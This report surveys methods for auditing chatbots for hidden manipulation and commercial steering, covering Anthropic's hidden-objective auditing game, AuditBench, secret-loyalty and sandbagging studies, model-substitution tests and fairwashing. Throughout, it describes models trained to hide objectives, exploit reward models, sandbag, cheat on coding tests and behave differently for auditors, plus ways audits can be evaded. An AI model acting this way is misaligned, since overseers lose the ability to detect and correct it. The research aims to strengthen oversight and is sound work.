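If GPT-4.1 flags 19.6% of a model's outputs and its false-alarm rate is 19%, the estimated prevalence of manipulation is (0.196 − 0.19) / 0.61, or about 1%. But if the false-alarm rate on that model is 18%, the estimate rises to 2.6%, and if it is 20%, the estimate is negative. People would have to label about 24,000 clean outputs to measure the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point. A margin of two points needs only about 1,500 labels, which is enough to detect manipulation in 10% of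 outputs but not in 1%. The labellers would also have to agree on what counts as manipulation, and in the Gemini experiments experts and ordinary people often did not.

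## Do white-box methods find more than black-box ones?

An auditor who can only read a model's outputs may need tens of thousands of them to detect manipulation that occurs in one answer out of a hundred. Inspecting the model itself might be quicker. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits require white-box access, and researchers have since tested white-box tools on models with planted behaviours. These tools have often done no better than well-chosen questions. The clearest gains have come from reading the training data and from comparing a model's weights with those of an earlier version.

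### The argument for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box auditors can't try every conversation, so they test the ones they think are relevant and can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual ones. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Auditors also can't rely on a language model's explanations of its answers, because these often don't match how it reached them. Auditors can prove that a model has a fault by finding an output that shows it, but they can't rule out faults by checking any finite number of outputs.

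White-box access gives the auditor more methods than black-box access. The auditor can use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, to guide a search for prompts that cause failures. The auditor can also alter the model's activations directly, or train the model further to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor testing for sycophancy, in this case whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering. White-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier to guess from the chatbot's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can tell, the chatbot is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

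This test is much less useful when the classifier succeeds, as it probably would with any capable chatbot. A model that has just read "I'm a lifelong conservative" needs to keep track of that fact to follow the conversation, whether or not it panders. The auditor would still have to compare answers, or change the internal record of the user's politics and see whether the answers change.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the results of black-box tests accurately reflect how the system behaves in practice. The tests also work on any model, whatever its internal design. An interpretability tool, by contrast, may give the auditor a wrong reading of the activations.

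Developers may object that white-box audits could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their methods through an interface that never releases the weights, or work at the company's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

### One secret and four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, describes an auditing game that tested different kinds of access to a model. The researchers invented 52 faults in reward models, the programs that imitate human ratings and score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that presented the faults as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had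 learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit this objective.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages through a programming interface. According to online notes on the paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, only two teams could use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates a model's activations into a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers work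 out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all succeeded, and the fourth team, which lacked that access, failed. The successful teams broke through when they found the few training documents that described faults in reward models. They could then read the full list of faults or ask the model what it knew about them.

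The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the features that became active, and found one that also responded to the incriminating documents. Anthropic's researchers later searched the training data for the same sentence using an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. This found the documents equally well, so the team's success does not show that interpretability was necessary.

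The sparse autoencoder did better on another task. When the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe, the active features included some about faults in reward models as well as some about cooking. Searching the training data for the recipe found only other recipes. The researchers also switched the suspicious features on and off, which showed that these features helped cause the model to add chocolate. An auditor who suspected a sponsorship could use the same method to test whether a feature for the sponsor's name was affecting recommendations.

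The game is better evidence for outside-the-box access than for white-box access. The fourth team had neither the model's weights nor its training data, so its failure doesn't show which it needed more, but the researchers call the data crucial, and the search result supports them. Four teams are also too few for firm conclusions. The training data contained documents that explicitly described the secret, which a commercial developer would have no reason to write. A company can reward engagement by setting a reward weight in a configuration file, and an auditor searching the training text might find nothing about it.

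In one black-box technique from the game, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. If the company trained only the assistant's replies to keep a secret, the message it writes as the user may reveal it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, note that this revealed the faults in 1.2% of samples from the original model, while asking the model to continue a third-person description of the assistant revealed them in 11.4%. Neither technique worked on their own version, built on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, even though they had not trained it specifically to resist them. A sparse autoencoder still found a feature that became active whenever the model exploited one of the faults. But the feature also responded to chemistry and machine learning, and nobody tested whether investigators could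 have worked out its meaning.

In a different game, even fine-tuning the models didn't help investigators much. They had to decide which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Jordan and Joseph report in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the investigators classified one model correctly using black-box tools and probes of the activations, and two after they could fine-tune the models.

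### Thirteen toolkits on 56 models

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but automated investigators can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved Anthropic's game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents.

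AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 times on each model with each of 13 toolkits, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The basic toolkit only let the investigator write system prompts and chat with the model. Each of the other 12 added one tool.

| Tool | How it works | Needs weights? | Success rate |
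|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | The investigator asks questions | No | 35.5% |
| Prefilling | The investigator writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues | No | About 35% alone, 51.6% with an assistant |
| Sampling user turns | The model writes the user's next message | No | About 35% alone, 53.2% with an assistant |
| Text completion | The model continues a text with no chat format around it | No | About 35% alone, 58.0% with an assistant |
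| Petri | An automated agent turns short scenarios into long conversations and scores them for worrying behaviour | No | 30.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Lists the features active inside the model | Yes | Little benefit |
| Logit lens | Shows which words the network favours partway through its computation | Yes | Little benefit |
| Activation oracle | A second language model describes the activations in words | Yes | Better than chat on 8 of 14 behaviours, on the easiest models |
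| Honesty steering | Adds a pattern to the activations that should make answers more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The assistant in the table is another language model that writes a varied batch of inputs, runs them and returns the answers. When Sheshadri and colleagues first announced the results in March 2026, they reported about 37% for plain chat and over 50% for the best assisted tools. The table uses the newer figures from their paper.

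The assisted tools are black-box because they don't need the model's weights, but they do need control over the conversation's format. Someone who uses a chatbot through its ordinary website can't write the start of its reply, make it speak as the user or remove the chat format. Plain chat is therefore the fairest guide to what such an auditor could achieve, unless the company offers more access.

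The averages also combine very different results for different models. Some models learned their behaviour from invented documents and others from example conversations. To discourage confessions, the researchers trained models to imitate evasive answers, and penalised some of them for confessing as well. White-box tools helped on the easiest group, the models trained on documents without the penalty, where they averaged 46.9% and plain chat averaged 40.2%. On conversation-trained models without the penalty, they beat plain chat by less than one percentage point. On models trained with the penalty, they did worse than plain chat, by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 for conversations.

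The best black-box tool, assisted text completion, also does worse on conversation-trained models. It identified the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of investigations of the two document-trained groups. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded only about 31% of the time on the conversation-trained models, which is no better than plain chat. This is discouraging, because a company is more likely to train a sales assistant with examples or rewards than with essays about how it sells.

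The type of behaviour also mattered. Investigators using plain chat reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, because the models showed them in nearly every conversation. A developer might want all three for commercial reasons, so an auditor doesn't always need privileged access to notice behaviours of this kind.

Behaviour that depended on the context was much harder to find. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Plain chat rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. Assisted sampling of user turns exposed it in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another. This worked because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated them with how it treated other users. Plain chat also often missed a subtle preference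 for Russia's geopolitical interests. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a separate study, found that five black-box techniques never detected a loyalty when auditors did not know whom the model served.

White-box tools can find more than plain chat, but other black-box methods can do as well. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On the easiest version, plain chat found the scepticism in 1 of 16 investigations, sparse autoencoders in 8, and activation oracles in 14. Assisted prefilling and assisted text completion, which are both black-box, each found it in 15.

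### How investigators wasted good evidence

Several tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use, partly because it hardly tried them. In two thirds of the investigations where it had text completion without an assistant, it never used the tool. With prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway, such as a polite greeting, instead of one that might lead to a confession.

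Some tools also distracted investigators. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and investigators followed these false leads. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those using plain chat, and half of them spent their questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so they did not suit many of AuditBench's behaviours. They did help with one behaviour that unfolds over several turns, deferring to users who are wrong. Investigators found it in 41 of 64 investigations with Petri and 17 with plain chat.

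The investigator sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence it had. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, Petri's summaries accurately described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator reported sycophancy.

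Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the researchers chose it, so a stronger investigator might waste less, and a human can help too. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations per model. Its overall report exposed only one saboteur, although it had almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. Petri lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results, many of which showed other kinds of erratic behaviour. A researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations correctly identified all five models within two hours.

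These saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so the result is a best case for detection. But it suggests that auditors could easily improve their checks for commercial steering by reading the conversations that score highest for favouring a sponsor, even if the average score looks normal.

### What a model's written reasoning gives away

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a booking assistant writes in its reasoning that it should mention the sponsor first, an auditor who can read that reasoning hardly needs to inspect the weights.

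In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of a small open model to have one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor then investigated 163 of these models. With black-box access, it did better on models whose written reasoning more often relied openly on the bias when they gave biased answers (ρ = 0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between the three biases.

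White-box tools helped the auditor, but not reliably. All three that the researchers tried helped it find the racial bias, but one of them, honesty steering, made the auditor worse at finding the age bias.

Wang and colleagues trained the models only on which answer to choose, not on their reasoning. Training that affects the reasoning can make it less revealing. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that penalising shortcuts in a model's written reasoning made the shortcuts less visible.

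A developer that wanted to hide a harm it had trained into a model could use such a penalty to keep admissions out of the model's reasoning. An auditor should treat an admission in the reasoning as strong evidence, but give little weight to its absence unless the developer can show that it did not train the reasoning to look harmless. The reasoning can also be misleading without such a penalty. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback almost always described their harmful advice as good for the user.

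White-box tools ought to be most valuable when a model's explanations are missing or false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 small models that each made yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For instance, a model might decide whether to recommend a car based on its age and price. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule honestly, some to give no explanation and some to describe a false rule. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one white-box tool, and had to predict further decisions.

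When the explanations were honest, the investigator did at least as well by reading them as by using any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based tools, which estimate how much each fact affected the decision, improved the investigator's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens did not reliably help.

Part of this disappointing result may be due to flaws in the test models. Wang and colleagues found that the original training had damaged the ability of Pando's models to chat and reason normally. They retrained 80 of them with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Interpretability tools that failed on the original models might therefore work better on commercial models, whose general abilities are intact.

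### Making a model describe itself, or comparing it with an earlier version

Two newer methods use the weights for training instead. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of one open model, each with a different known behaviour. They then trained a small add-on that made each copy describe its behaviour when asked. The add-on also worked on copies with behaviours that weren't in its training.

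On AuditBench, an investigator with this add-on succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. The researchers report 53% for the best black-box tool, but AuditBench's newer figure for assisted text completion is 58.0%, which leaves the add-on almost no advantage. The add-on also exposed 16 of the 52 behaviours planted in the open copy of Anthropic's game model, compared with only two without it, but it never exposed the objective behind them. An auditor might similarly learn that a booking assistant prefers certain airlines, hides layovers and discourages comparison, without learning that it does all this to raise revenue.

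Shenoy and colleagues had the model from before each behaviour was added. An outside auditor of a finished chatbot may have to train the add-on on a model that already has the behaviour. In a test of this situation, the share of answers that correctly described the behaviour fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. This was still better than asking the models directly, which never worked.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) rely on having the earlier version of the model. They gave a small open model a hidden preference for Fanta, which appeared when someone asked about drinks and almost never otherwise. Reading the training text would not have exposed the preference, because the text was about unrelated subjects and the preference came from slight differences in word probabilities.

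To find such a preference, the auditor takes the earlier version, freezes its weights and adds a small trainable attachment. The auditor then trains the attachment to make the earlier version imitate the suspect one on 5,000 ordinary prompts, by minimising

average over prompts of D(suspect model ‖ earlier model + attachment)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities for the next word differ. The attachment has about 4 million adjustable numbers and the model about 3 billion, so the attachment can't copy every difference. It learns the most consistent one first. If the suspect model slightly favours Fanta on every prompt, while its other changes vary from prompt to prompt, the attachment learns that preference and misses much of the rest. The combined model then mentions Fanta even in unrelated conversations.

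Petri identified the hidden preference for Fanta in 33% of sessions with the suspect model and in 100% with the combined model. For a hidden preference for owls, the rate rose from 37% to 70%. Larger attachments of a different kind could copy more of the differences, but they never raised the rate for Fanta above 47%.

This is the strongest result for white-box access on anything resembling commercial steering, but the test favoured the method. The researchers had adapted Petri to look for preferences, which was the kind of problem the model had. They also suggest that the attachment worked so well partly because its structure resembled the way they had planted the preference.

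The developer could also undermine any comparison of versions by supplying an earlier one that already has the preference. This is less of a problem when a company builds its product on an open model, because anyone can download the original. If the booking company had fine-tuned Llama, the auditor would need only the modified weights from the company.

### Is a commercial model easier or harder to audit?

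In some ways, planted behaviours are probably easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually add them by training the model briefly on one subject, which leaves clearer traces inside the model than a preference built up over months along with thousands of other changes. The investigators also know that there is something to find. AuditBench counts one correct guess out of ten as a success, but in a real audit, nine false accusations against a company would discredit the correct one.

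In other ways, real commercial behaviour may be easier to find. AuditBench's investigators did not know whether to look for flattery or concern for inanimate objects. An auditor of a shopping assistant knows how the company makes money and can often find out who its advertisers are. The behaviour also has to affect enough purchases to be worthwhile for the company, so it can't be as rare as behaviour that only a secret password triggers. Current models are also far more capable investigators than Claude Haiku 4.5.

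Whether the developer wants the behaviour hidden matters more than either of these. The closest match to that situation is AuditBench's most secretive models, which were trained on conversations and penalised for admitting their behaviour. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A real developer could also run the published audit tools on its own model and retrain it until they found nothing. The open copy of Anthropic's game model resisted two black-box techniques that it had no specific training against. It still had its telltale feature, but nobody had tried to remove it.

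For commercial steering, white-box access is worth requesting mainly if it comes with an untouched earlier version of the model or the training data. Without either, an auditor would probably learn more by spending the time on matched pairs and better questions. Petri can run such questions at scale, but the auditor would have to replace its scenarios about sabotage with ones about sponsors, subscriptions and lonely users.

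The company's help would improve even these black-box tests. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri the system prompts, tool descriptions and code from real products. Petri's conversations then passed as real in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. The models' rate of cheating did not change significantly, but *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the context an automated auditor receives can affect what it finds.

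## What if a model behaves differently for auditors than for the people it targets?

A test can measure a model's answers accurately and still miss a harm if the model, or the company that serves it, treats auditors differently from everyone else. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests, and AI auditors can learn from how engineers discovered this.

### How a road test exposed Volkswagen

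American emissions rules relied on a laboratory test, in which a car drives on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what three diesel cars emitted on real roads. The award for the project was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

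For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on motorways, in cities and through hills. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars were under the limit in the laboratory. The third exceeded the limit only on hilly roads. The researchers did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

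The road test revealed a discrepancy but not its cause, and the engineers warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Federal and Californian regulators investigated further and demanded an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised official tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. The software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. About 482,000 cars in the United States were affected, and they emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

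Volkswagen's software could recognise the laboratory test because the procedure was fixed and known in advance, but the road test worked because it resembled ordinary driving. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that federal regulators then told carmakers they would add tests for such software.

A chatbot audit can also be recognizable from well-known benchmark questions, thousands of short prompts from one account, or the use of an API, the programming interface that software developers use instead of the app. A model could learn to respond to these signs, or the company could send suspicious requests to a different model. Meta has already exploited a regulator's habits by cleaning up the results of searches that Japanese officials ran in its Ad Library. According to the Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management, Meta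 put this tactic into a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States and Europe. Meta also rechecked the advertisements that each new search returned, so an auditor's search could help remove evidence.

### How much does the auditor need to know?

A model can also escape detection without recognising a test if it misbehaves only in conversations that auditors are unlikely to try. Lamerton and Roger studied this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Their models secretly served the interests of one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act. They did so in about 70% of test conversations of this kind, but in at most 1% of those where acting would help a different politician.

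The researchers then audited the models with five levels of knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Best result for any fixed technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal to somebody | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the kind of conversation that brings out the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the name of the principal | 17% |
| 5 | Everything in levels 2 to 4 | Used only to confirm the loyalty |

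The five fixed techniques were direct questions, prefilling the model's answer, prefilling its private reasoning, text completion and sampling user turns. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level. Knowing what kind of user to imitate did not help, but once auditors knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 5 of one model's 30 answers.

A rate of 17% is high enough that an auditor who collects 30 answers would almost certainly see the loyalty at least once. But when planted examples made up a smaller share of a model's training data, no technique exposed the loyalty in more than one answer out of 30.

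Petri, the automated auditor, could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from untrained ones at the first four levels. At the fifth, the smallest loyal model showed the behaviour in 40% of conversations, but its untrained counterpart gave loyal-looking answers in 70%, so an auditor needs a comparison. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed techniques on one model with other politicians' names and found the behaviour in 18% of answers for the true principal and 4% to 8% for four others.

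Checking the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each training set and rated how concerning they were. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. At 6.25%, three of five were planted, and at 3.125%, one of three. An investigator could easily read the few conversations with the highest rating.

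The check would be much harder if the planted examples were rarer. If one conversation in a thousand were planted, a random sample of 100 would include no planted conversations about 90% of the time, and the auditor would need to sample roughly 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including one. The planted examples also stood out because they encouraged violence or sabotage, whereas a conversation in which an assistant recommends a sponsor's flight looks like ordinary advice. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated developer might craft training data that passes such checks.

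These were small models with one narrow behaviour, which appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the prepared ones, so some audits may have failed because there was little to observe. The samples were also small. Finding nothing in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. But larger samples would not always help, because cryptographers have proved that some planted behaviours would escape any practical amount of testing.

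### Accounts that look like ordinary users

The closest equivalent to the Volkswagen road test is to use a chatbot's own app, through accounts that the company cannot link to an auditor. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues opened new ChatGPT accounts and had another language model play a user drawn to conspiracy theories or showing signs of mania or psychosis. They ran 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, each 20 exchanges long, half in the app and half through the API.

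OpenAI offers these API versions for evaluating how ChatGPT behaves, but their results differed from the app's. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the differences were smaller and went the other way. In August 2025 the GPT-5 API showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

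GPT-4o looked worse through the API, which auditors normally use, so this difference doesn't suggest that OpenAI was deceiving them. But an API test can give the wrong answer about the app. Short tests can also mislead. In the app, GPT-4o referred users to help most often around the fourth exchange and less often later, so an auditor who stopped there would have missed the decline.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann et al., 2026) reports a larger comparison, covering seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers sent the same questions to each app and its API within seconds of each other. One test measured sycophancy with pairs of stories about personal conflicts, in which the second story reversed who was in the wrong. A sycophantic model sides with the storyteller both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 percentage points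 better on this test through the API than in the app.

The researchers tried to recreate the apps by adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden system prompts to the API. This reduced the average gap across all tests from 6.5 points to 6.4. They could not confirm that each app and API used the same model, so the cause of the gap is unknown. Auditors of commercial steering face a similar problem, because *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that shopping answers in apps and APIs displayed different sources.

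Testing the app is slow. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy messages by hand. Wang and colleagues automated the work but limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services or triggering their bot defences. At that rate, collecting the 66,000 answers that an auditor might need to detect manipulation in 1% of outputs would take 55 days. The companies' terms of service may also forbid automated use.

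A new account also lacks the history of a real user's account. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, so they could not test whether ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made it more likely to reinforce a delusion. An auditor could use an account for months before testing the model, though this would take time and require paying for subscriptions. Even then, a model that manipulates only susceptible users, like the models Williams and colleagues trained, may respond to details that an auditor would not think to imitate.

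### Conversations from real users

Users can supply that history by donating their own conversations. The company cannot clean up a conversation that took place before the auditor asked for it, and the donor does not have to imitate anyone. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same prompts produced different answers in real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions than they did with a model that had no memory of the user.

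Mozilla's study of YouTube suggests that auditors can collect donated data from thousands of people. But chatbot conversations are more private than lists of recommended videos, so recruiting donors and removing personal details would probably cost more. The people most attached to a chatbot may also be the least willing to hand their conversations to its critics. If a model targeted 2% of users, even a random group of 100 donors would have a 13% chance of including none of those users.

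A donated conversation doesn't show how the model would have treated somebody else. The auditor can resend the donor's messages from a new account and compare the answers. If the model encouraged an isolated donor to keep chatting but didn't do so when the messages came from the new account, that would be a reason to test the difference systematically. The comparison becomes less reliable as the conversation goes on, because the donor's later messages were responses to the original answers.

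### Starting with who would profit

Since the success of Lamerton and Roger's audits depended on knowing the principal, an auditor should list who might benefit from a model's behaviour before testing it. For a shopping assistant, the list could begin with its advertisers, such as the 191 that researchers found in ChatGPT.

Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible principal under every condition that might bring out the loyalty, but the number of tests grows quickly. With 191 advertisers, ten kinds of customer and 20 conversations for each combination, the auditor would need 38,200 conversations. If each of the 1,910 combinations had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 95 would look suspicious by chance. Testing those again with new conversations would leave about five. The auditor can reduce the work by starting with the companies that pay most and the customers who spend most,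 but this would miss a sponsor with a secret contract.

### Does the company serve the model it submitted?

A company could also submit a harmless model for an audit and serve a different one to the public. *Model Equality Testing* tests for this by comparing the public service's answers with the submitted model's. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 services that offered Meta's open Llama models, spending less than $1 on each, and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had released. A mismatch doesn't prove deceit, since a provider may have compressed the model to save money.

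A company can make substitution harder to detect by using the other model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the same test did no better than chance when the provider replaced 20% of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, handles this by scoring each answer separately. The auditor runs the submitted model on the text of the answer and calculates

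z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the improbability of the word at position t under the submitted model, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that improbability when the submitted model is writing. An answer from the submitted model usually scores near zero, and one that scores above 3 probably came from elsewhere. Honest providers use different randomness settings, which shift all the scores together, so the test corrects for that shift before counting high scores.

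On 26 honest services, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In most experiments, 200 requests detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time, for less than $0.16 in fees. But in one experiment the test never detected a substitute that was an earlier release of the same model.

The auditor also needs the submitted model's weights, which the developer of a closed model would have to provide. Even then, the test would miss a harm already in the submitted model. It would also miss a company that switched models only for vulnerable users, because the auditor's requests would all go to the submitted one. Scoring donated conversations might reveal the switch, although the chatbot's memory and hidden instructions could also make the submitted model's answers look unusual.

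### When the company knows the questions

In an official audit, the company often knows which questions come from the regulator. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who has only the company's answers to these questions cannot detect a company that alters them just enough to pass. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) adds that a company with a large model can do this with little loss of accuracy, and argues that regulators need more than black-box access.

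A developer may need to change very few of a model's answers to pass an audit. Suppose a regulator checks whether a lender's model approves men and women at similar rates, using 200 applications from each. If the gap is one percentage point above the permitted level, the lender can hide the excess by changing two answers.

Godinot and colleagues make this harder by hiding the regulator's questions in a larger set. The company first answers the whole set and commits to its answers. The regulator then reads a random selection through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the company from learning which answers the regulator reads. To be confident of passing, the company has to falsify answers throughout the larger set.

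The regulator includes some questions to which it already knows the model's true answers, for instance because it asked them earlier through the public service. If the company alters m of n answers, the chance that at least one of k such questions exposes it is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

where q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a check question. In an experiment with records of American criminal defendants, the researchers calculated how many answers a company would have to change to hide half of its model's racial disparity. The number rose from 39 out of 1,389 in an ordinary audit to 156 out of 2,778 with the hidden questions. With 50 check questions, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%. On a hate-speech dataset where one group was very small, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

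The cryptography adds little overhead, but the company has to take part, and the larger set must represent the product's real use. The researchers tested the method only on models that give yes-or-no answers. Chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single mismatch with an earlier answer would not prove that a company had altered anything. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) instead relies on the auditor's expectations of how an honest model would answer, which are harder to specify for open conversation than for loan applications.

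All of these methods assume that the auditor is honest. Hiding the questions from the company would not help if an auditor passed them on. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers several auditors who pool their results while one of them secretly works with the company.

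## Which records would show what the developer intended, and who can obtain them?

Tests of a chatbot's answers can establish what it does to users, but rarely why. An auditor who can obtain the company's records and check that they are genuine can often find out the reason.

### What each record could prove

| Record | What it could prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model scores on paired answers | Training favoured flattery or a sponsor, whatever the written policy was | Whether anyone at the company knew |
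| Instructions to human raters | The company asked raters to prefer the behaviour | Whether raters did as it asked |
| Training data | Someone added examples of the behaviour | How much they changed the finished model |
| System prompts with their edit history | Who asked for the behaviour, and when | Anything that training put into the model |
| Metrics used to approve releases | The company let engagement or revenue decide launches | Whether they decided this launch |
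| A/B results | The company saw the effect on users before the launch | Whether it measured harm at all |
| Staff warnings | Somebody foresaw the harm by a certain date | Whether the people in charge read them |
| Advertising contracts | The company had a financial motive | Whether engineers acted on it |

An auditor should look for records that connect a motive, such as a contract, to a change in training, such as a new reward weight. Suppose an airline agrees in March to pay the booking company each time its assistant recommends the airline, and in April an engineer adds a reward for naming that airline. The timing makes an accident unlikely. A contract that pays for clicks on labelled advertisements would be much weaker evidence of intent, because the company can earn that money without changing the assistant's advice.

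Instructions to raters can make a developer's intent look better or worse than it was, because the reward model learns from the raters' choices and not from the instructions. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to choices that Google's Gemma made under the guidance of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its model should behave. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still gave it a positive weight. A written policy against flattery therefore doesn't clear a company whose reward model favours it, though the reward alone doesn't prove that anyone asked for flattery. The paper also describes a version of the reward model that could not give undesirable behaviour a positive weight. A company that found such a weight and could have used this constraint, but left the weight in place, would be tolerating the harm.

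Auditors should ask for raw results as well as summaries. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as a negative one. The error was small, but a single answer can matter in a survey with few participants.

### Probing a reward model

The reward model is a good place to look for a developer's preferences, because it turns them into scores. An auditor can test it with pairs of answers that differ in only one respect.

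To test for flattery, the auditor first needs a flattering and a plain version of the same answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a language model write them. One instruction asks it to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language without going over the top, and another asks it to remove any such text. The auditor can score the two rewrites against each other, so that both versions have been through an editor. The result is

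reward gap = (average score of flattering answers) − (average score of plain answers)

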